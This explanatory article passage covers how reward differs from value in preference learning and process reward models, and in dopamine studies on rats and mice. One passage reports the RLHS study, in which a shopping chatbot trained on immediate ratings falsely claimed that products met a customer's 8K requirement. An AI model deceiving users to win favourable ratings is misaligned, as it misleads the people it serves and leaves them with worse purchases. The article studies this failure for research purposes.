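The three-state example shows the same effect. If the agent uses the fully conflated rewards of 0, 18.6 and 19.8 but considers only the next state, it follows the best policy. From the middle state it moves on, because 19.8 is more than 18.6. If it instead maximises the long-run average of the same rewards, it follows the worst policy. Conflation may therefore become a bigger problem if developers use such reward models to train agents to maximise reward over many steps.

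Even for single replies, this defence works only if the person estimates value accurately. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot can influence that estimate. Their shopping assistant had access to the features of three products, while the customer, played by a larger language model during training, had to ask about them. They trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's needs. In one example, the first version falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer required, while the second correctly said that none did.

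The researchers then tested both versions in a study with 200 people. True utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price:

| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | Satisfaction after it (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
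| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied at first, but those who used the first version were much worse off. A rating at the end of the conversation is partly a prediction of how the purchase will turn out, and the first version had learned to raise that prediction. The theorems describe a different failure, in which people's expectations are correct and the agent lingers in an intermediate state. Still, the result shows that a chatbot trained on anticipated value can learn to make people expect a good outcome without delivering one.

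Process reward models can also mix up reward and value, since many learn to estimate the chance of success. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns that this may limit how well they perform and generalise. One common labelling rule, described in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), marks a step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. Suppose a false claim leaves a 10% chance of success. With eight continuations, the rule would label the claim as correct 57% of the time.

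### Separating goals from expectations

Marklund and Van Roy propose to learn two functions from people's choices, one for reward and one for the value people expect. The agent then keeps the reward function and works out values from its own knowledge of the environment. The method can tell reward from value because a state adds its reward to the score of a clip that passes through it, but adds its relative value if the clip ends there. In the three-state task, the middle state adds −1 in the first case and 18.6 in the second.

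The method also works when people's expectations are wrong, which is its main improvement over the advantage-based approach. Suppose a person wrongly believes that a robot can leave a grid on the left and reappear on the right, next to a treasure. The person will prefer clips in which the robot goes left. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct would assign a high reward to the left edge itself. The method can instead attribute the preference to the value the person expects and leave the reward at the treasure.

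Marklund and Van Roy prove that a reward function learned in this way ranks endless futures as the person does if two conditions hold. Some reward function must be able to express the person's preferences, and the person must judge each clip by the future they imagine following it. That imagined future must have the same long-run pattern wherever the clip ends, which rules out clips that the person expects to cause permanent damage. The method can also fail if people choose by advantage and are mistaken about the environment, but so can the other two methods in the paper.

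They tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who had the same goal. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The method recovered the same reward function from both, although their choices differed. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than twice the 6,800 that Ibarz and colleagues used for an Atari game. Comparing only clips that end in the same state sped up learning, because the expected values then cancel. The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes, so the test doesn't show whether real people do.

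Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate reward from value perfectly, and small errors can matter. If the true rewards in the three-state example are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, overestimating the middle state's reward by about 0.06 is enough to trap the agent there.

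## Reward and value in animal behaviour and dopamine signals

Someone watching an animal choose is in much the same position as the assistant who watched Alice pick vegetables. A rat that presses a lever to hear a tone may like the tone itself, or may press because the tone used to come before food. Experimenters have an advantage over the assistant because they control almost everything the rat has learned about the tone.

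### Pressing a lever to hear a sound

Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, trained rats with four ten-second sounds, A to D. In the pairing phase, the rats heard A just before B and C just before D, 12 times each, without food. In the food training, they heard B and D 48 times each over four days. Two sucrose pellets followed B, and nothing followed D.

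One group of 15 rats had the food training before the pairings, which is called second-order conditioning. Another group of 22 rats had the pairings first, which is called sensory preconditioning. In both groups, A came before B but never before food.

The researchers then removed the food port and put in two levers. Pressing one lever played A for two seconds, and pressing the other played C. In a later session, the levers played B and D. A cue is a conditioned reinforcer if an animal learns a new action that produces the cue but no reward, and psychologists usually take this as a sign that the cue has value. Finally, the researchers put the food port back, played the sounds without food and measured how long the rats spent at the port.

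| Order of training | More presses for B than for D | More presses for A than for C | More time at the food port during A than during C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food training, then pairings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pairings, then food training | Yes | No | Yes |

The rats that had the pairings first went to the food port when they heard A, so they had learned that A leads to B and B leads to food. But they would not work to hear A.

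The evidence is less direct for the rats that had food training first, because the statistical test combined A with B. These rats pressed more for those two sounds than for C and D, with no sign that the effect differed between A and B. For the other rats, the effect was clearly larger for B than for A. The researchers analysed the groups separately, so they did not directly test whether the order of training changed how much rats pressed for A.

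### Why the order of training matters

Temporal-difference (TD) learning predicts this effect of order on lever pressing. Suppose the food gives a reward of 10, γ is 0.9, the step size is 0.1 and all estimates start at 0. After 48 rounds of food training, B's estimate is about 9.9. When A then comes before B for the first time, the TD error at the start of B is 0 + 0.9 × 9.9 − 0 ≈ 8.9, which raises A's estimate to about 0.9. Each pairing also lowers B's estimate, because no food follows.

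In the opposite order, B's estimate is still 0 during the pairings, so every TD error is 0 and A's estimate does not change. The food training later raises B's estimate, but A's stays at 0 because the rat does not hear A during that phase.

| Order of training | Estimate for A at the end | Estimate for B at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Food training, then pairings | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Pairings, then food training | 0 | 9.9 |

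All of these numbers except the zero depend on the step size. They fit the lever pressing but don't explain the visits to the food port, since an estimate of 0 for A gives the rat no reason to expect food. To expect food, the rat needs to know which sound follows which. The successor representation stores this, but it would also give A a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 as soon as B predicted food, and the rats should then have pressed for A. Sharpe and colleagues speculate that a rat can predict food from A without automatically giving A any value.

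Devaluation experiments, in which researchers let an animal eat the food and then make the animal ill, support the idea that the two behaviours measure different things. Afterwards, rats normally stop going to the port when they hear a preconditioned cue, but they will still learn to press a lever for a cue that used to come directly before the food. The port visits depend on whether the rat wants the food now, whereas the lever pressing depends on a value that the cue gained before the food was devalued.

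Seitz, Blaisdell and Sharpe (2021), in *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine*, review similar evidence for responses to A itself. After second-order conditioning, researchers either played B repeatedly without food, until animals mostly stopped responding to it, or devalued the food. The animals responded just as strongly to A as before. After sensory preconditioning, the same procedures weakened or removed the response to A. A stored TD estimate of A's value would match the second-order result, because it stays the same when B's estimate changes, at least until the animal hears A again.

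The match is imperfect. Some attempts to repeat the result in people failed, and Seitz and colleagues suspect that animals can form several kinds of association during second-order conditioning. When the outcome is a shock, for example, the learning depends on a brain region that links cues to specific outcomes. An animal that learned only a single number for each cue's value would not need those links.

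### Dopamine as a TD error

Neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in several brain regions, including the striatum. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) proposed that the activity of these neurons in monkeys signals errors in predicting future reward. Neuroscientists usually call this signal a reward prediction error.

Starkweather and Uchida (2021), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, describe the pattern of dopamine activity behind the proposal. Before training, dopamine neurons respond to food or drink. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, the neurons respond to the cue and respond less to the reward itself, and their activity falls below normal if the reward does not arrive.

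A small example shows why this pattern suggests a TD error. Suppose a cue appears, a waiting period begins one step later, and food with a reward of 10 arrives one step after that. With γ = 0.9, the waiting period has a value of 10 and the cue has a value of 9. The cue arrives at random after a long gap, so the value just before it is close to 0.

| Event | Reward | Value of the new state | TD error |
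|---|---|---|---|
| The cue appears | 0 | 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1 |
| The wait begins | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Expected food arrives | 10 | 0 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Expected food fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Food arrives without a cue | 10 | 0 | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 |

A neuron that signalled reward would respond to food whether or not the animal expected it, while one that signalled value would stay active throughout the wait. The dopamine pattern resembles the last column. However, the response to expected food usually shrinks without disappearing, probably because the animal cannot time the food exactly.

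The resemblance extends to tasks with several rewards. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multistep task in which monkeys' dopamine responses matched the difference between the sum of several future rewards and its prediction. This is stronger evidence than results from a task with one reward, where predicting the next reward is almost the same as predicting the return.

### A gradual shift from reward to cue

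In the key-room example, the TD errors moved back towards Start over several episodes. Many TD models predict a similar movement in dopamine activity, but for years experimenters found only a growing response at the cue and a shrinking one at the reward.

Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020), in *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, found the missing backward shift in dopamine responses in mice. The mice learned for the first time that an odour predicted water. The researchers lengthened the delay between the odour and the water, and measured dopamine in the striatum with a fluorescent sensor. Early in training, dopamine during the delay peaked shortly before the water. The peak then moved towards the odour in every mouse, by an average of about 4 milliseconds per trial. At that rate, it would take about 250 trials to move by one second.

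The peak also moved, but faster, when experienced mice learned that a familiar odour now predicted water. With a new odour, experienced mice also had an immediate response, probably because they generalised from earlier odours, and this response partly hid the moving peak. The mice's licking did not shift in time in the same way, so movement is unlikely to explain the result.

The shift is evidence for bootstrapping in particular. Amo and colleagues simulated a learner that updates every moment of the delay from the final outcome, as Monte Carlo methods do, and its errors did not shift. In their TD simulation, a small error shifted backwards, and a slow fluorescent sensor made it easier to see by summing activity over time. But some versions of TD learning pass errors back over many steps at once, so the earlier failures to find a shift had not ruled out TD learning in general.

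### Silencing dopamine when a cue begins

A response to a cue could still signal the cue's value, since a cue that predicts food has a high value and also produces a large TD error. Starkweather and Uchida discuss an experiment on rats that aimed to separate value from TD error, as do Seitz and colleagues. It used optogenetics, in which researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and then switch them on or off with a laser. Here the laser briefly silenced dopamine neurons around the start of a cue that already predicted food.

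In the second-order part of the experiment, a new cue came before the learned one. Silencing dopamine at the start of the learned cue made the rats learn less about the new cue. Both accounts predict this result, because silencing dopamine would remove the error that teaches the rats about the new cue if dopamine carries the TD error, or the value the brain needs to calculate that error if dopamine carries value.

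The other part used blocking, in which animals learn little about a new cue when it appears with one that already predicts the same food. In TD terms, the learned cue makes the food fully expected, so the error at the food is 10 − 10 = 0 and the new cue gains no value. If the laser removed the learned cue's value, the food would be unexpected again and the rats would learn about the new cue. If it removed only the error at the start of the learned cue, the food would still be expected and blocking would persist.

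| What the laser removes | New cue before the learned cue | New cue together with the learned cue |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Little learning | Learning |
| TD error | Little learning | Little learning |
| *Observed* | Little learning | Little learning |

The results fit a TD error. Starkweather and Uchida call the design compelling but point out two weaknesses. The laser was on only briefly, so a value signal might have recovered before the food arrived. The researchers also did not record the dopamine neurons, so it is unclear exactly how the laser changed their activity.

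### From a value signal to its temporal difference

If dopamine neurons signal a TD error, some other part of the brain has to estimate value, and the brain has to calculate how that estimate changes from moment to moment. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, studied both steps in mice. They focused on the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and on D1 neurons, which carry one type of dopamine receptor.

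Natural rewards set off learning throughout the brain, so the researchers replaced them with light that stimulated dopamine fibres in this one region. They adjusted the stimulation to release about as much dopamine as a drop of water. Stimulation followed one odour in 75% of trials and never followed another.

Over many days, the mice developed a dopamine response to the first odour, a dip when expected stimulation did not come, and a smaller response to expected stimulation. All three are signs of a TD error, but the dip and the response to the odour were small, at about 5% of the response to unexpected water.

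In the D1 neurons, by contrast, the response to the first odour grew with training. These neurons also stayed more active after that odour than after the other one, even through the time when stimulation would have come. Campbell and colleagues call the signal "value-like" because it predicts the stimulation, which stands in for reward, but does not respond directly to the dopamine that the stimulation releases. Neurons with the other main type of receptor, D2, showed no such increase with training.

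The researchers then stimulated the D1 neurons in seven patterns in mice without this training and measured dopamine. The D1 neurons' activity closely followed each pattern, while dopamine followed changes in the stimulation. Dopamine rose when stimulation began and fell below normal when it stopped. When stimulation started strongly and then faded, dopamine rose at the start and stayed low during the decline.

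Dopamine also stayed slightly below normal during steady stimulation. This distinguishes a TD error from a simple rate of change, which would be zero. For a value that changes continuously, with no reward arriving, the TD error is:

(rate of change of V) + ln(γ) × V

Because the logarithm of a discount factor below 1 is negative, a steady value gives a negative error. Value should rise as a reward gets closer, so a steady value means the reward is not approaching as expected.

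Campbell and colleagues fitted this equation to the activity of dopamine neurons and estimated γ at 0.53 per second. A steady value of 10 would then give an error of about −6.3 per second. A version with γ fixed at 1, which responds only to changes in value, was much worse at predicting new data. More complicated versions did no better than the TD equation.

The estimate is close to the 0.56 that other researchers had obtained from mice doing a task with delayed rewards, but another study found about 0.9. The difference is large:

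| Delay before the reward | Weight at γ = 0.53 per second | Weight at γ = 0.9 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 53% | 90% |
| 5 seconds | 4% | 59% |
| 10 seconds | 0.2% | 35% |

With a discount factor of 0.53, food at the end of one of Sharpe's ten-second sounds would have almost no value when the sound began. A single discount factor this low therefore seems unlikely to account for everything animals learn. Campbell and colleagues suggest that individual dopamine neurons have different discount factors and that the neurons together determine how animals value delayed rewards, but this has yet to be tested.

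In a final experiment with real water, the researchers silenced the lateral nucleus accumbens with a drug. The dopamine response to a learned odour shrank and the response to expected water grew sharply, but the response to unexpected water did not. Removing the value estimates in the numerical example above has the same effect, lowering the error at the cue from 8.1 to 0 and raising the error at the expected food from 0 to 10. The experiment makes it less likely that the circuit works only under artificial stimulation, though Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that natural behaviour also involves other circuits.

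### Learning from dopamine without gaining value

Other experiments suggest that dopamine does more than teach animals about value. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* reports that rats' dopamine neurons respond to preconditioned cues, which have never come directly before reward. It proposes that the neurons use value the rat infers from what it knows. But the lever experiments found no sign that such cues have value, so the neurons may instead have signalled an error in predicting events of any kind.

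To test this, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, triggered short bursts of dopamine activity while rats learned. In their first experiment, cue A already predicted a sound, X. A new cue, C, then appeared with A, so the rats would normally have learned little about C. For eight rats, the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons at the start of X. After X was later paired with food, these rats went to the food port more during C than during a comparison cue. The stimulation had helped them learn that C leads to X. But they did not press a lever more to get C, although a positive TD error at X should have given C some value.

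A second experiment relied on the finding that, in sensory preconditioning, rats that hear A before B 48 times later respond less to A than rats that hear the pair 12 times. This may be because they come to treat "B after A" as different from B alone. Rats that received 12 pairings with dopamine stimulation also responded less to A, as though they had received too many pairings. If the stimulation had added value to A, they should have responded more.

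In a third experiment, one sound led to food only if a light came first, and another sound led to food only if the light did not. Dopamine stimulation after the light helped rats learn these rules faster. After 280 trials with stimulation, these rats still pressed no more for the light than rats without stimulation did.

In all three experiments, the evidence about value is that the researchers found no difference in lever pressing, but the groups were small, with 6 to 14 stimulated rats. The first experiment also had only eight stimulated trials with C. The third had many stimulated trials, so its result is harder to dismiss as a product of too few trials.

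These findings need not conflict with Campbell's. Sharpe and colleagues mention another study in which a cue did become a conditioned reinforcer after many pairings with dopamine stimulation, with nothing else happening at the same moment. The stimulation also came alone in Campbell's task, but in Sharpe's experiments it came at the start of another cue, which gave the rats something else to learn about. Dayan showed with the successor representation that a TD error can also teach predictions of events, so the same kind of signal could support both kinds of learning.

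Rats moving freely through a maze seem to use both kinds of learning. According to *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023), dopamine rose as rats ran towards possible rewards, in proportion to the value of each location. When rewards changed, some values changed step by step along the path a rat had taken, as TD learning predicts. Others changed throughout the maze, which suggests that the rats inferred them from a model of the maze's layout.

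### Does the brain look forwards or backwards?

A more radical alternative, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), replaces the TD error. Whereas TD learning predicts what tends to follow a cue, an animal in ANCCR that receives a reward looks back at which cues tend to come before it. In this account, dopamine helps the animal learn which events cause which.

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) compared the two theories in mice. An odour was followed by water 75% of the time. One group then received extra water without warning in trials that had previously been empty. Another group received the same amount of extra water, but a different odour signalled it.

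In both groups, the original odour was still followed by water 75% of the time. However, it now preceded only half of all water deliveries, and the chance of water on trials without it had risen from 0 to 50%. Simple measures of the association between the odour and water are therefore the same for both groups, whether calculated from odour to water or from water to odour. But the mice that received unannounced water licked less after the original odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. Those that received announced water licked about as much as before, and their dopamine response fell only a little.

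TD learning can explain a weaker response because the error at the odour depends on the value just before it. If the animal in the earlier example already expected some free water, so that the interval before the cue had a value of 3, the error at the cue would fall from 8.1 to 5.1.

The difference between the groups is harder to explain, because both received the same amount of water overall. A TD model with no states between trials predicts no change in either group, while one that tracks time perfectly predicts a fall in both. Qian and colleagues found a way of representing the interval that reproduced the results, and neural networks trained by TD learning developed a similar representation without being given it. The network result weakens the objection that the researchers simply chose states that fit their data, but TD learning still makes no firm prediction here until someone specifies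 the states.

Some evidence supports ANCCR. Dopamine sometimes climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward, and ANCCR predicts that this ramp should depend on how often events occur. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* confirmed this prediction in experiments that varied the time between trials, both with sounds and in a virtual-reality task. TD models can also produce ramps if value rises steeply enough near the reward, so the ramps alone don't show which theory is right. Qian and colleagues compared the two theories' predictions directly in the extra-water experiment, which makes its evidence against ANCCR stronger than the evidence for ANCCR from ramps.

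### Dopamine and behaviour in the same moment

In most of these experiments, researchers use an animal's behaviour to infer what it has learned. In TD models of licking, researchers usually assume that a mouse licks more when the value of a cue is higher, and that dopamine affects licking only by changing that value over many trials.

Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*. In Qian's experiment, mice licked less after the original odour even though it was just as likely to lead to water as before. The odour's value had not fallen, and may even have risen if the extra water later on is counted. Licking instead followed the TD error at the odour, which had fallen.

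Hennig and colleagues looked for the same relation within individual mice, using recordings from several earlier studies. On trials with a larger dopamine response to the odour, mice tended to lick more before the water came. At the end of training in Qian's experiment, the correlation between the two averaged 0.33. Licking also tended to increase just after bursts of dopamine between trials, when no odour was present, except in mice that were receiving announced extra water.

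A correlation could also arise because a mouse smells the odour more clearly on some trials, which would raise both its estimate of value and its TD error, or because it is more alert. The best evidence that dopamine affects licking directly comes from an earlier experiment in which researchers silenced dopamine neurons during the cue on a random half of trials. Mice licked less on those trials. Hennig and colleagues simulated this experiment and found that a model in which licking depends only on value could not reproduce the difference. They know of no other experiment of this kind that chose the silenced trials at random, so the conclusion needs more support.

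If it holds, licking is an unreliable measure of value because part of it reflects the TD error on that trial. Hennig and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate the error from dopamine but cannot directly measure a cue's value.

### Locating reward in an animal

The designer of a computer program writes its reward function, whereas evolution has presumably shaped an animal's, and experimenters have to infer it. They usually treat food or water as the reward. But after a rat has been ill, it will no longer work for the same sucrose pellet, so the reward must depend on the state of the animal's body as well as on the pellet. The pellet's sweet taste could also be rewarding in itself or a learned sign of the nourishment that follows.

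Dopamine stimulation adds to the confusion. The rats in Sharpe's 2020 experiments would press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, which might suggest that dopamine is the reward. A TD error would have the same effect. If stimulation adds an amount b to the error, the error becomes:

R + b + γV(S′) − V(S)

This is the same as the error for an ordinary reward of R + b. An animal that learns from dopamine as an error signal would therefore learn to seek stimulation just as it would learn to seek food.

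Recordings of TD errors cannot settle the question either. In the earlier example, the errors were 8.1 at the cue, 0 at the expected food and −10 when the food did not arrive. An animal that predicted nothing would have the same errors if the cue gave a reward of 8.1, expected food gave 0 and missing food gave −10. This is another case of the shaping theorem, with the values of the cue and the waiting period as the potential.

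Early in training, a new sound produces little response and the food produces a large one, which suggests that the later response to the sound comes from learned value. This inference assumes that the animal starts with no expectations about the sound. An animal that found the sound rewarding but began with suitably negative expectations would have identical prediction errors throughout training, by the same reasoning as in Wiewiora's comparison of shaping with initial estimates. The assumption of no expectations is far more plausible for a rat hearing an unfamiliar sound, but the recordings alone do not show that it is true.

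The rat's behaviour can also help test whether A is a reward in itself or has only learned value. In the lever sessions, pressing played A without B or food. If A has only learned value, each presentation should reduce it. With the numbers used above, A's estimate would fall from 3.4 to about 0.4 after 20 presentations, and the rat should lose interest. If A were a reward in itself, the rat would have a reason to keep pressing. The test has to run for a long time, though, because learned value can persist after the original reason for it has gone, as when rats work for a cue that predicts food they no longer want.
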